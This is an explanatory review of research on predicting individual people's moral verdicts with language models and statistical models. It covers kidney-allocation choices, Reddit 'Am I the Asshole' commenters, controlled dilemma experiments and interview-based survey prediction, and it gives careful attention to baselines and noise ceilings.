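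People generally gave age the most weight, but a young patient who drank heavily and had had cancer could still lose to an older one. Several models instead chose by a single trait. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 always chose the younger patient, regardless of drinking or health, and Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B always chose the lighter drinker. Such rules give the same answers as people when the other facts favour the same patient or matter little, so a test with only easy cases would not reveal them. On the choices that Boerstler and colleagues designed, the models agreed with people when people clearly favoured one patient, but on several of the contested choices most models preferred the patient fewer people chose.

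The models also seldom expressed indecision when they could flip a coin instead of choosing a patient. People flipped the coin at fairly similar rates across the different choices. Claude 3.5 Haiku used it more often than the other models, but still much less often than people did. Replacing the coin with options such as "Both patients are too similar" or "I need more information" made little difference. Hadi Hosseini, who led the study by Dickerson and colleagues, suggests that people may flip the coin to avoid responsibility for the outcome. If so, a coin flip does not always mean that someone finds the two patients equally deserving, and a predictor should treat it as a separate answer.

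The researchers pooled 30 choices from each of 132 people, fine-tuned four small open-weight models on them, and tested the models on ten further choices by each person. The models received no information about who was choosing. Fine-tuning raised their accuracy on individual choices from 54–58% to 69–77%. The best model, Qwen-3-14B, reached 76.7%, and a simple decision tree trained on the same pooled choices reached 77.6%.

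GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the person's own choices in the prompt, scored well below a decision tree given no information about whose choice it was predicting. Even the small neural networks fitted to each person separately beat the tree by only about five points. The tests held out different choices, so the comparison is rough. Most of the accuracy that seemed to come from knowing the individual could be achieved by knowing how people in general weigh age, drinking and dependents.

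With training, the models learned to predict coin flips more often, but not to predict when a person would flip. More than 60% of their coin-flip predictions were for choices where the person had picked a patient, and they missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had flipped the coin. The pooled data show how common indecision is, but which patients people are undecided about varies from person to person.

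### What a test on individuals has to beat

To show that a model can use information about a particular person to predict their verdicts, a researcher first has to test whether it does better than guessing the majority's verdict on each dilemma. Guessing the single most common verdict for every dilemma is too weak a baseline, because a model can beat it just by identifying which cases most people condemn.

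A stricter comparison also allows for how lenient each person is. A simple statistical model can do this by adding a number for the dilemma to a number for the person:

ln(P(acceptable) / P(unacceptable)) = leniency of people in general towards this dilemma + this person's extra leniency

If Luis condemns more than most people, this predictor answers "unacceptable" for him on more of the close cases. It cannot represent him as strict about partners but relaxed about money. A language model that beats it has probably learned something about which cases he objects to, not only how often he objects.

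If nobody else has judged a dilemma, neither comparison is possible, but the researcher can run the same language model with the information about Luis and then again without it, or with someone else's information in its place. The difference in accuracy shows how much his own information contributed.

A predictor can also correlate highly with individual ratings on a scale without distinguishing between people. In the 2026 study by Dillion and colleagues, people's ratings of the same scenario had a standard deviation of about 1.35 points. If the scenario averages have a standard deviation of 2.5, a predictor that gives everyone the average rating will correlate with individual ratings at 2.5 / √(2.5² + 1.35²) = 0.88. Subtracting each scenario's average from the ratings before calculating the correlation removes this problem.

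The same study includes one test of predictions about individuals. Llama 3.3 70B received the age, sex, country, education, employment, religion and place of residence of 16,000 survey participants and predicted their answers to the 36 family questions. Its predictions correlated with the real answers at 0.28. Some of this modest correlation must come from knowing which statements most people agree with, so it overstates what the demographics revealed about each person. Dillion and colleagues warn against treating their improved estimates of human variation as predictions of individuals.

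Dilemmas on which people agree can hide much of the difference between models. Suppose a test has 60 dilemmas on which 98% of people agree and 40 that split them 60 to 40. Always predicting the majority's verdict is right 0.6 × 98% + 0.4 × 60% = 83% of the time. If a personalised model scores 86% overall but does only as well as the majority's verdict on the easy dilemmas, it must be right 68% of the time on the contested ones, where the majority's verdict is right 60% of the time. Its advantage is eight points on the contested dilemmas but only three on the whole test.

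Researchers should therefore report results on contested dilemmas separately, with their own noise ceiling. People change their verdicts more often on close calls, so a ceiling measured on all 100 dilemmas would be too high for the 40 contested ones.

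## Do a person's past verdicts on everyday conflicts predict the next one?

Reddit's Am I the Asshole is convenient for studying this question because some of its users have judged hundreds of quarrels like the poker night, and their verdicts are public. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) lists the five codes commenters can reply with: YTA ("You're the Asshole") if the poster is in the wrong, NTA if the poster is not, NAH if nobody is, ESH if everybody is, and INFO if the commenter needs more information.

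Researchers tend to keep only the YTA and NTA verdicts. Plepi and colleagues used data that included only comments matched to one of these verdicts by a hand-made list of key phrases. Comments that blame both sides are therefore excluded, and the model never has to predict that verdict.

### What kind of evidence the forum provides

Commenters choose which posts to judge. Suppose Luis skips posts that leave him unsure and comments only when somebody's behaviour annoys him. His record will contain few cases he found difficult and will make him look stricter than he is. A model that predicts this record well could still do badly on posts that someone else chose for him.

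Keeping only active commenters narrows the sample further. Plepi and colleagues started with 364,000 verdicts by 104,000 people and kept only people with more than five verdicts, which left about 210,000 verdicts by 13,000 people. Those 13,000 had given about 16 verdicts each on average, compared with fewer than two for the 91,000 who were dropped.

Commenters can also read each other's replies before they write their own. If Dana scrolls past forty people who call the poster selfish, they may influence her verdict. This makes the crowd's verdict a better guide to hers than if she had judged alone, so any model that has learned how other people judged the same post looks better at predicting her own judgment than it is.

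The data don't include repeat verdicts from the same commenter on the same post, so they can't be used to estimate a noise ceiling, the highest score a model could reach given how consistently people judge. A score of 78 could be far from that ceiling or quite close to it.

Finally, a language model may have been trained on the posts and their verdicts. In checks by Russo and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini linked more than nine in ten retold posts to the forum at least once, which shows how familiar the material is. The model may have recognised the genre rather than remembered the thread, so the true rate of memorisation could be much lower. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* tries to avoid the problem by using 2,939 posts from January to March 2025, which is later than many publicly documented collections of training text. This precaution works less well for newer models,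 since one released in late 2026 may well have been trained on text from early 2025.

### Thirteen thousand commenters and a small encoder

The 2022 experiments by Plepi and colleagues are now mainly of historical interest, but they contain the clearest measurement of what a model gains from other people's verdicts on a post. Their encoder was a version of DistilRoBERTa, a small model from 2019 that turns a text into a list of 768 numbers. For the post itself, it received the title and not the story. (In preliminary trials with the full text, accuracy was slightly higher and macro F1 lower.)

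The best method tested was 86.0% accurate on new people but only 66.5% accurate on new posts. Its accuracy was 86.1% when both the commenter and the post could appear in the training data, so having seen the person before made almost no difference.

One of the simpler methods gave the model nothing about the commenter except an identification code. The code is meaningless for a commenter absent from training, because the model has never seen it paired with a verdict. The method still scored 84.3% on new people, and that accuracy came from the posts alone. Replacing the code with a summary of the person's comments raised accuracy to 86.0%, so what the model learned from the comments added 1.7 percentage points.

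On new posts, the five methods were accurate on between 66.5% and 69.6% of verdicts, below the 71% for always answering "not in the wrong". Their macro F1 scores ranged from 52.9% to 56.2%, somewhat above the 50% that Plepi and colleagues use as a baseline. Both results can hold because macro F1 gives each type of verdict equal weight, however often it occurs, whereas common verdicts count for more in accuracy.

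If 71 of 100 verdicts on new posts are "not in the wrong" and 29 are "in the wrong", always predicting "not in the wrong" gives an accuracy of 71% and a macro F1 of 42%. If a model instead predicts "in the wrong" for 25 of the posts and is right about ten of them, its accuracy falls to 66%, because it adds 15 errors and removes only ten. Its macro F1 rises to 57%, because it identifies some of the rarer verdicts. Choosing the 25 at random would get about seven of them right, for an accuracy of about 60% and a macro F1 of 50%.

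These invented figures are close to the real ones for the method with the highest macro F1. The encoder could partly predict which titles would draw criticism, but to improve accuracy, its predictions of criticism had to be right more than half the time, and they were not. Training encouraged such predictions because the researchers used a scoring method that gives extra weight to hard examples, to offset the shortage of "in the wrong" verdicts.

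It is less clear how much of this modest success came from knowing the commenter. Training had included other verdicts by the commenters on the new posts, so the model could learn who was strict and who was lenient even from an identification code. With that code as the only information about the commenter, the macro F1 was 55.0%, compared with 56.2% for the best method that used people's comments. All five methods included some information about the commenter, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of a person's general leniency from what can be predicted from the title alone.

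Having more of a person's past verdicts helped a little. Plepi and colleagues grouped people by how many of their verdicts were in the training data, up to 463, and found a correlation of about 0.2 between that number and the group's average accuracy. The correlation is probably weaker for individuals, because averaging within groups removes much of the variation among people.

Accuracy also varied widely among the 715 people who had at least ten verdicts in the test. Some of them may be easier to predict, but ten verdicts are too few to tell. If the model's true accuracy for a person is 67%, it will often get five or eight out of ten right by chance. Accuracy differed by at most about two percentage points between age groups or genders for any method.

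Plepi and colleagues also infer that personalisation helps more when the people in conflict are closer, but the evidence supports this less well. When the model was given a sample of the person's comments before the title, macro F1 averaged 61.6% on conflicts between strangers or co-workers, 64.6% on those between friends and the like, and 67.9% on family conflicts. However, scores also rose with closeness, from 58.9% to 64.5%, when the model had only the identification code. Commenters may simply agree more about family quarrels, which would make their verdicts easier to predict even without information about the person.

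### Matching cases by the values in conflict

A model that reads only titles is unlikely to work out why Dana sided with one poster and against another, but her comments often give the reason. Lee and Goldwasser made an early attempt to use such reasons in *Towards Explaining Subjective Ground of Individuals on Social Media* (2022). They trained separate classifiers for individual commenters. Because each person had left few verdicts to train on, they first trained the part that reads the text on a larger dataset, then shared it among the classifiers. The baseline classifier received only the situation. Other versions also used the person's earlier writing and learned which parts of it mattered for the current situation.

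In *SOLAR*, the study of the forum's eight most active commenters, Lee and Goldwasser (2025) replaced this training with retrieval and a much stronger model, GPT-4o from 2024. Their main method has three steps.

1. A language model reads each of the person's past comments and writes down which value they put above which other value. Suppose Dana once defended a man who went hiking alone on the day of a family lunch. The record might read "personal freedom over family expectations".
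2. For a new post, the system identifies the values in conflict and searches Dana's record for similar trade-offs. It compares them as lists of numbers, arranged so that texts with related meanings lie close together. The poker night shares hardly any words with the hiking trip, but both involve time to oneself against the wishes of someone close.
3. GPT-4o receives the new post with the five best matches and predicts whether Dana will find the poster's behaviour acceptable.

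The method can work only if people rank values differently and each person is reasonably consistent. To see how people differ, Lee and Goldwasser counted how often each commenter favoured one value over another when the two conflicted. When respect for personal boundaries conflicted with social and cultural expectations, one commenter favoured boundaries 90% of the time and another 45%. A third commenter put personal autonomy first in most conflicts, except when it conflicted with respect for authority. The eight commenters were much alike on other pairs. For example, nearly all ranked good communication above a value labelled "Emotional Influence and Accountability".

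To test consistency, the researchers checked whether values with similar meanings tended to win and lose together, and they did. This is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than asking someone the same question twice. The language model assigned the values after reading the person's comment, including the verdict, and may have described similar verdicts in similar terms because that makes a neater explanation. Lee and Goldwasser acknowledge that people need to check the generated values, and that the best check would be to ask the commenters themselves.

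### How much comes from knowing the person?

The prompts in the study differ only in which comments GPT-4o receives, so comparing them roughly measures how much the person's own record contributes. The table gives macro F1 on all test posts and on controversial ones, where fewer than 70% of commenters gave the majority verdict. Controversial posts make up about 45% of the test, or roughly 2,500 verdicts. The last column covers the two commenters who found almost every poster's behaviour acceptable.

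| Comments in GPT-4o's prompt | All posts, eight people | Controversial posts, eight people | Controversial posts, two lenient people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random comments by other people | 72.2 | 52.7 | 56.6 |
| Random comments by the same person | 75.0 | 55.4 | 59.6 |
| The person's comments on similar cases | 76.8 | 55.7 to 56.5 | 59.3 |
| The person's comments with similar value trade-offs | 78.1 | 60.6 | 64.2 |

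(The range in the third row covers two versions, one with the old comments in the prompt and one with only the titles and verdicts.)

On all posts, GPT-4o scored 72.2 with strangers' comments in the prompt and 5.9 points higher with the person's own best-matched comments. Randomly guessing each verdict as often as it occurs would score about 50. The full method gains 28 points over that baseline, and about a fifth of the gain depends on whose comments are in the prompt. The rest comes from GPT-4o's ability to predict how an ordinary commenter would react, or possibly from its memory of the thread.

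Lee and Goldwasser were surprised that strangers' comments worked so well. They suspected that GPT-4o falls back on its own judgment when the examples are irrelevant, and that this judgment resembles most people's in uncontroversial cases. The scores on controversial posts fit this explanation. GPT-4o scored 52.7 on these posts with strangers' comments, hardly better than guessing. Using the person's own well-chosen comments instead added 8 points, three quarters of the method's total gain over guessing on these posts.

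Knowing the person therefore matters most where people disagree, but the score on controversial posts is still only 60.6. Lee and Goldwasser describe the overall performance as suboptimal. RoBERTa, a small 2019 encoder they fine-tuned for comparison, scored 60.0 on the same posts. With 2,500 verdicts, chance can easily produce a 0.6-point difference.

Replacing a stranger's random comments with random comments by the person adds 2.8 points on all posts and 2.7 on controversial ones. Part of this gain may come from showing how lenient the person is, since even a few random comments by Luis show that he condemns a lot. Choosing comments on similar cases helps somewhat on all posts, but adds at most about a point on controversial ones. Matching by values adds another four or five points on controversial posts.

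However, the description of the values has to be fairly specific. When the researchers sorted comments by ten broad values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, the score on controversial posts was 55.0, slightly lower than with randomly chosen comments by the same person. They think ten categories are too abstract to capture how people's views of a situation differ. A simpler approach, making sure that the similar cases included opposite verdicts by the person, raised the score to 57.5, perhaps because the contrast shows which differences between cases matter to that person.

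The two lenient commenters are a harder test, because the model has to find their rare objections. Small encoders mostly failed to do this. On controversial posts, DistilBERT, another small model from 2019, scored 42.0 for these two, no better than the score expected from always answering "acceptable". GPT-4o with matched trade-offs reached 64.2.

To see what a macro F1 of 64 means, suppose Dana objects to the behavior of ten out of 100 posters, and the model also predicts ten objections. If three of those predictions are right, macro F1 is 61, and if four are right, it is 67. In this example, a score of 64 corresponds to finding about a third of her objections, with about twice as many false alarms as correct predictions of an objection.

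These comparisons could overstate the value of personal information if strangers' comments mislead GPT-4o, for instance when the prompt for Luis contains five verdicts by someone much more lenient. Some of the 5.9 points would then come from removing misleading comments rather than adding informative ones. Testing a prompt with no comments would help separate these effects. The comparisons could also understate the value of personal information if five comments are too few to convey what a record of more than a thousand contains.

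The comparison on controversial posts also lacks a predictor that gives the forum's majority verdict. By definition, between 50% and 70% of commenters on such a post support that verdict, so a typical commenter agrees with it somewhat more often than not. GPT-4o with strangers' comments seems to be poor at identifying it. The matched comments could therefore help partly by improving the model's guess about the majority, because a comment on a related conflict contains arguments that other people would accept too.

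Memorised threads would probably affect the overall scores more than the differences between the prompts' scores. If GPT-4o has memorised that most commenters sided with the poster, it can use this whichever comments the prompt contains. Memorisation would inflate the differences only if GPT-4o connected the comments in the prompt with the same person's verdict elsewhere, which is possible but seems less likely when that verdict is one comment among hundreds.

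### More people and stronger models

Eight people with over a thousand verdicts each are a narrow basis for conclusions about anyone else. Plepi and colleagues' data leave out the least active commenters, and the average record still has only about 16 verdicts. A search for similar trade-offs in a record that short will often find nothing close to the new case. Lee and Goldwasser report notable improvements for people with limited data, so the method may not need a very long record, but this doesn't settle whether it would work for someone who has judged only a dozen quarrels.

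The choice of model may matter as much as the number of people. GPT-4o is far weaker than the leading models of late 2026. In the kidney experiments by Dickerson and colleagues, a list of the person's own choices improved the predictions of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, but not those of GPT-4o. If the same holds for everyday quarrels, a stronger model could predict verdicts more accurately from the same comments, and could also use hundreds of them instead of five.

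Recent work on the forum has mostly not tested this possibility. Russo and colleagues compared models with the split among commenters, and *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* collects models' own verdicts on the posts. Neither study requires a model to tell commenters apart.

A stronger test would use several hundred commenters with records of different lengths and only posts written after the model's training data ends. It would compare prompts containing the person's own comments, a stranger's comments or no comments, and report how often the forum's majority verdict matches each person's. Commenters would still choose which posts to judge and could still see other people's replies. Researchers can avoid both problems only by choosing the dilemmas themselves and having people judge them alone.

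## What do experiments with a controlled set of dilemmas show?

In an experiment, people judge dilemmas that the researchers chose, without seeing anyone else's replies. But experiments collect fewer verdicts from each person than Reddit does, because few volunteers will judge a thousand dilemmas.

### A separate model for every participant

Deng and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind with 600 everyday dilemmas drawn at random from an existing collection, setting 120 aside for testing. Each of 200 people recruited online answered yes or no to 300 dilemmas: 230 from the training set, 60 from the test set, and ten attention checks on which nearly everyone agrees.

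The researchers made each personal model by training the BERT group model, which had been trained on 120 people's answers, further on one participant's answers mixed with some of the group's. This raised accuracy on individuals' own answers from 60.2% to 63.4%. The personal models (59.6%) and the group model (59.5%) were about equally accurate on the group's answers.

These numbers imply a gain of 3.2 percentage points from personal training, but a figure caption in the same paper gives an average improvement of 2%. The paper doesn't explain the difference, so a gain of two to three points is the safest assumption.

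It is also unclear whether the group model was trained on other people's answers to the dilemmas used for scoring. The paper describes 120 test dilemmas, but it also describes a four-to-one split of the answers into training and validation data, and it doesn't state whether the accuracies come from the test dilemmas or the validation data. If they come from the test dilemmas, the model was scored on dilemmas it hadn't been trained on. If they come from the validation data, a random fifth of the answers to the training dilemmas, the model had typically been trained on over 40 other people's answers to each dilemma. An accuracy of 60% would then be rather disappointing, since that many answers usually show which verdict is more popular.

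The study has no majority baseline, so a reader can't tell whether 63.4% is better than always giving the same answer. It also doesn't compare the personal models with a per-person majority baseline, which could matter more. Suppose half of the participants say yes to 65% of the dilemmas and the other half to 45%. Always predicting "yes" is right 55% of the time. Predicting "yes" for the first half and "no" for the second is right 60% of the time. In this example, knowing only how often each person says yes adds five points, more than the personal models gained in the study.

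There was no retest either, so the noise ceiling for these dilemmas is unknown. If people are about as consistent here as they were in the repeated kidney choices, the ceiling is far above 63.4%.

Deng and colleagues also sorted the dilemmas into three levels by how evenly people's answers split. Both kinds of model became less accurate as disagreement increased. The personal models did slightly worse than the group model when disagreement was low or medium, and better when it was high. This fits the finding from Reddit that information about the person helps most on controversial posts. When nearly everyone agrees, a personal model that departs from the common verdict because of a quirk it picked up from 200 answers will usually be wrong.

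However, the breakdown is hard to reconcile with the overall gain. If the three levels contained equal numbers of answers and the personal models did worse on two of them, they would need to gain almost ten points on the third to be 3.2 points ahead overall. The researchers may have calculated the breakdown on the group's answers, where the two kinds of model tied, but the paper doesn't specify this.

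Neither kind of model gave much indication of which dilemmas divide people. The group model's uncertainty had almost no correlation with human disagreement (0.01), and after personal training the correlation was only 0.13. The researchers also gave all 600 dilemmas to DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model from late 2024. Its answers were more polarised than people's, and its uncertainty was also a poor guide to people's uncertainty.

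### Dilemmas chosen to divide two people

In a follow-up, Deng and colleagues took pairs of participants and selected dilemmas on which their personal models predicted different answers. For example, Dana's model might predict "yes" and Luis's "no". The researchers then checked whether the two people really disagreed and, if so, whether each had given the predicted answer. For comparison, they repeated the procedure with dilemmas selected by a zero-shot model, which had not been trained on the participants' answers.

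According to the paper's chart, the pairs disagreed on 43% of the dilemmas selected by the personal models and 37% of those selected by the zero-shot model. When they disagreed, each person gave the predicted answer 77% of the time with the personal models and 48% of the time with the zero-shot model. The paper reports these differences as gains of 6 and 29 percentage points over the zero-shot model.

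These figures imply that both predictions were right on 33% of the dilemmas (0.43 × 0.77). On the 57% where the two people agreed, exactly one prediction was right, because the models had given opposite answers. The accuracy of the individual predictions was therefore 33% plus half of 57%, or about 62%, close to the 63.4% in the main experiment. The same calculation gives 49% for the zero-shot model, which is about chance.

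The 77% is the better evidence that the personal models had learned something about individuals, because the popular verdict doesn't help predict which of two people will say yes when they disagree. But knowing which person is more lenient does help. Suppose Dana says yes to 70% of dilemmas and Luis to 45%, and their answers are otherwise unrelated. They will disagree on 52% of the dilemmas, and Dana will be the one who says yes in 74% of those disagreements. So a model could come close to 77% by always picking the more lenient person, without having learned which dilemmas either of them objects to.

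Deng and colleagues present the follow-up as evidence that AI systems can manipulate moral judgments, and they call for ethical guidelines. But the models only selected which dilemmas people saw, and the experiment didn't test whether anyone changed their verdict. It supports the narrower worry that someone with personal models of two people could choose topics on which the two are more likely to disagree.

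### Five minutes of questions

A personal model of this kind needs about 200 answers from each person. The researchers suggest that future systems could instead generate the dilemmas that would reveal the most about someone's values. Li, Tamkin and colleagues had already tried something similar with the June 2023 version of GPT-4 in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023).

The moral part of their study was about when, if ever, it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread. It had 121 participants, in four groups of about 30, and each person had up to five minutes to convey their views.

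- One group wrote a paragraph about their views without any questions from the model.
- For another, GPT-4 invented specific cases for the person to judge, such as stealing from a large corporation to feed one's family.
- A third group answered GPT-4's yes-or-no questions. One was whether stealing is ethical if you can afford the bread but the shop is closed.
- The last group answered open-ended questions, for instance about how hunger and poverty affect the ethics of stealing.

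GPT-4 chose each new question based on the answers so far. Afterwards, participants judged a set of new cases written by the researchers. GPT-4 received each participant's paragraph or conversation record and estimated the probability that they would find each case acceptable. Its score was the average probability it gave to the participant's actual verdicts. For example, if it put the chance of "yes" at 0.8, it scored 0.8 when the participant said yes and 0.2 when they said no.

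Questioning people improved this score significantly compared with giving GPT-4 no information about them. The paper plots the size of the gain but doesn't give a number. Yes-or-no questions also did better than people's own paragraphs, but the groups were too small to rule out chance.

The score can improve even when the predicted verdicts stay the same, for example if GPT-4 raises its estimate from 0.6 to 0.8 for someone who says yes. Li and colleagues therefore also measured how well the estimates separated the cases a person accepted from those they rejected. By this measure, the gains over no information were generally smaller and less certain.

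The comparison with no information shows that the conversation helped, but the study lacks a majority baseline. The researchers report how divided people were as entropy, which is 0 bits when everyone gives the same answer and 1 bit when a yes-or-no question splits people evenly. The average was 0.77 bits over all the questions, including those about news articles and email addresses. With that much disagreement, always guessing the more popular answer would be right between 62% and 77% of the time, depending on how the disagreement is spread over the questions.

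Participants took the test straight after the conversation, could look back at what they had said, and never judged the cases a second time. The researchers told them to follow their intuition if it conflicted with their earlier answers, but couldn't verify that they did. Someone who has just told a chatbot that stealing for survival is fine may feel bound to accept stealing in the next case about hunger, which would make them easier to predict than they would be a month later. The conversations didn't seem to push people towards any particular view, since about the same share of people accepted each case whether they had answered questions or written a paragraph. But the conversations could still have made each person's judgments more consistent, which this comparison can't detect.

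People also overestimated how well they had explained their views. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated how well they had covered the bread question at 5.4 on average before seeing the test cases and 4.8 afterwards. This is a reason to question people about specific cases, because a written statement of principles will omit circumstances that its author hasn't thought of.

Li and colleagues also compared the ways of questioning on simulated participants, having GPT-4 answer as a Kantian or a utilitarian, for example. The methods that worked better on simulated people generally also worked better on real ones for news articles and email addresses, but not for moral questions. In one task from the benchmark *BoxingGym* (2025), a language model questions a simulated participant about whom a self-driving car should save. The participant's preferences are fixed numbers, so the task can test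 whether a model asks informative questions, but the results may not carry over to real people, whose preferences are less orderly.

*On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) uses simulations to examine this problem. In active learning, the system asks the question it expects to be most informative. This required fewer questions than ordinary questioning when the simulated person made small random errors, but it could do worse when their preferences were very unstable, probably because the most informative questions tend to be close calls, where people change their answers most. The method also depended on a suitable model of how the person decides. If someone follows a few if-then rules but the system assumes they add up weighted factors, it may choose the wrong questions.

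### Borrowing from other people's answers

Another way to predict a person's verdicts from few answers is to use other people's answers to estimate the range of likely views. *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2018) did this without a language model. It used data from the Moral Machine, a website where visitors decide whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should save. A session has 13 scenarios, each with two possible outcomes. In one scenario, the car either stays on course and kills three elderly pedestrians or swerves and kills its three passengers, one of them a child.

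The model describes each outcome by features of those who would survive, such as how many are young, female or doctors. As in the kidney studies' model of paired choices, each respondent has a weight for every feature, and the logarithm of the odds that they swerve is the weighted sum for swerving minus the weighted sum for staying on course. Suppose Dana gives each life a weight of 0.5 and adds 0.8 for a child. If swerving saves one child and staying saves two adults, the difference is 1.3 − 1.0 = 0.3, and her probability of swerving is about 57%.

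Thirteen choices are far too few to estimate 18 weights reliably. Kim and colleagues therefore assumed that each person's weights come from a bell-shaped distribution for their group, such as a country. They jointly estimated the group's average weights, how much people differ, and each person's weights. This is called a hierarchical Bayesian model because it has a group level above an individual level and uses the data to update both.

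A simpler case with a single preference shows how the borrowing works. Suppose that when a car can save either a younger or an older person, people in Luis's group save the younger one 70% of the time on average. Luis has faced two such choices and saved the older person both times. His own record suggests that he will never save the younger one, but two answers are weak evidence. A compromise is

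estimate = (k × group rate + n × own rate) / (k + n)

where n is the number of his answers and k expresses how alike the people in the group are. With k = 10, the group counts as much as ten answers of his own, and the estimate is (10 × 0.7 + 2 × 0) / 12 = 58%. The best prediction is still that he will save the younger person. If he chooses the older person in all of his first eight cases, the estimate falls to 7 / 18 = 39%, and the prediction changes. In a group whose members differ widely, k might be only 2, and his first two answers would already bring the estimate down to 35%.

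The full model can also use a person's choices about one feature to estimate the weight they give another. If people who give children a high weight tend to do the same for pregnant women, Dana's choices about children shift the estimate of the weight she gives pregnant women, even if she has never judged a case with one.

To test the model, Kim and colleagues trained it on the first eight choices of between 4 and 128 people and predicted each person's other five. Its accuracy improved as they added people. A version that estimated each person's weights separately didn't improve, because it couldn't use one person's choices to learn about another's. The full model also did better than a version that gave everyone the same weights, so accounting for differences between people improved the predictions. As with the bread study, the paper shows the accuracies only in a chart. The study had no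 retest, although people did take longer over choices that were close according to the model, as in the kidney studies.

Kim and colleagues' model assumes that every additional person or feature adds a fixed amount, but some people don't decide that way. In kidney choices, some consider only whether a patient has any dependents, not how many. Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, built personal models that first learn how someone simplifies each fact about the patients and then combine the results into a choice. These models predicted kidney choices at least as accurately as earlier kinds of model. They were compared only with other personal models, so the results show the value of describing better how people decide, but not how much any of the models improves on predicting the popular choice.

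### Large models on life-and-death choices

Kim and colleagues' method required someone to list a dilemma's relevant features in advance. A large language model can read the dilemma in ordinary prose, but recent studies of these models on life-and-death choices mostly examine the models' own answers or their imitations of a type of person. Dickerson and colleagues' kidney experiment, which used GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, is still the clearest test of whether such models can predict an individual's choices.

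*The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) compares how people and 19 configurations of language models allocate a kidney between two patients, one who never harmed their own health and one who did but has since stopped. About 68% of people gave the kidney to the first patient, and most of the others left the decision to chance. The models rated allocation based on past behaviour as much more unfair than people did (5.6 versus 3.9 on a seven-point scale) and generally favoured neither patient. Using a model's own choice as the prediction would therefore be wrong for most people, whereas always predicting the most common choice would be right for about two thirds of them. The study compares groups, so it doesn't test whether a model could identify the people in the remaining third.

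Research on medical triage, where someone must decide whom to treat first, comes a little closer to personalisation. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024) tested models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, small by current standards, by instructing them to decide according to an attribute such as fairness or moral desert. The models were generally best at following a medical protocol and worst at fairness. *ALIGN* (2025) continues this work with software for comparing models and attributes on cases such as one where a thief is more seriously injured than another patient. An answer counts as correct if it fits the chosen attribute, so to predict Luis's decision this way, a researcher would already have to know how much he cares about what patients deserve.

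*Personality-based alignment of large language models and its impact on moral judgment* (Li, Jiao and colleagues, *Acta Psychologica Sinica*, 2026) shows how a model can go wrong when it infers moral verdicts from a description of someone's character. The researchers gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and ERNIE 3.5, all models from 2022 or 2023, one-sentence descriptions of personality. One described a forgiving, gentle, easygoing and patient person, and another described someone without those traits. The models then judged 60 sacrificial dilemmas. For comparison, 215 people judged the same dilemmas and completed a personality questionnaire a day later.

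The table shows how often people and GPT-4 accepted sacrificing one person to save several. The human figures are for the 27% of people who scored highest on each trait and the 27% who scored lowest.

| Trait | People, high | People, low | GPT-4, high | GPT-4, low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty and humility | 45% | 51% | 13% | 97% |
| Agreeableness | 54% | 44% | 15% | 74% |
| Conscientiousness | 55% | 50% | 19% | 28% |

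GPT-4 predicted the right direction for honesty and humility, but it predicted a difference of 84 percentage points when the actual difference was six. GPT-4 and the other two models all predicted the wrong direction for agreeableness and conscientiousness. Agreeable people accepted sacrifices somewhat more often than disagreeable people, but the models predicted that they would accept them less often.

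These errors would matter for individual predictions. A researcher who used GPT-4's more frequent answer for each type would predict that agreeable people refuse and disagreeable people accept, and would be right about 45% of the time. The opposite rule would be right about 55% of the time, so even correct use of this trait would beat a coin flip by only a few percentage points. Li, Jiao and colleagues made no predictions about individuals and had no baseline for them. Participants took part in two sessions but judged each dilemma only once, so there is no retest.

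*Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (2026) uses a person's choices in place of a trait description. Participants first make six decisions about dividing points between themselves and someone else. In one of them, the options range from 100 points for themselves and 50 for the other person to 50 for themselves and 100 for the other person. The model receives these choices and predicts what the same participant will do in a game where self-interest conflicts with the common good. A matching prompt leaves out the six choices so that their contribution can be measured. However, the prompt with the choices also states that the participant "will act accordingly during other tasks", and people who share points generously in one task don't always do so in another.

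## Do interviews, surveys and personality profiles add accuracy?

An interview or questionnaire covers much more of a person's life than a list of past verdicts, but most of it has no direct bearing on the dilemma at hand. In a study of 1,052 Americans, Park and colleagues tested whether such material improves predictions. Participants completed a two-hour interview, then filled in the General Social Survey, a long-running questionnaire about American life and opinion, and filled it in again two weeks later.

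Claude Opus 5.5 then predicted each person's first answers to 150 of the survey questions. Its input never included the person's answer to the question it was predicting.

| Information in the prompt | Accuracy | Normalised accuracy | Distance closed between demographics and retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age, gender, race, ideology and party | 60.4% | 0.76 | 0% |
| A short self-description | 59.7% | 0.75 | −4% |
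| Answers to other survey questions and a personality test | 69.3% | 0.87 | 47% |
| The interview | 69.4% | 0.87 | 47% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 0.92 | 65% |

The third column normalises accuracy by dividing it by 79.5%, the share of answers that people repeated after two weeks. Demographics give a normalised accuracy of 0.76, only slightly more than the 0.75 from always choosing the sample's most common answer. The last column is more informative because it leaves out what the model could predict from demographics alone.

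People still cite the 85% figure from the 2024 version of the study, but it is a normalised accuracy, not the percentage of answers the model got right. The current version also excludes 27 questions that nearly repeat ones the interviewer asked.

Even the 65% for the combined prompt is probably too high, because the noise ceiling can be higher than test-retest agreement. Someone who gives their most likely answer with probability m will give the same answer twice with probability at least m², however many options there are. With agreement at 79.5%, the ceiling could therefore be as high as √0.795, or 89%. If it is, the combined prompt closed only 43% of the distance.

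The timing also helped the model, because the survey answers in the prompt came from the same round as the answers it had to predict, and a passing mood could affect both. When Park and colleagues scored the predictions against the answers people gave two weeks later, accuracy with the combined prompt fell to 70.7%, while accuracy with demographics hardly changed (60.3%). This is a fairer comparison with a two-week retest, and it reduces the 65% to 54%.

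The interview and survey answers improved accuracy by about the same amount for a newer model as for an older one. GPT-4o, from 2024, scored 56.2% with demographics alone and 68.3% with the interview and survey answers, a gain of 12.1 percentage points. Claude Opus 5.5 gained 12.4 points and was about four points more accurate than GPT-4o with either prompt.

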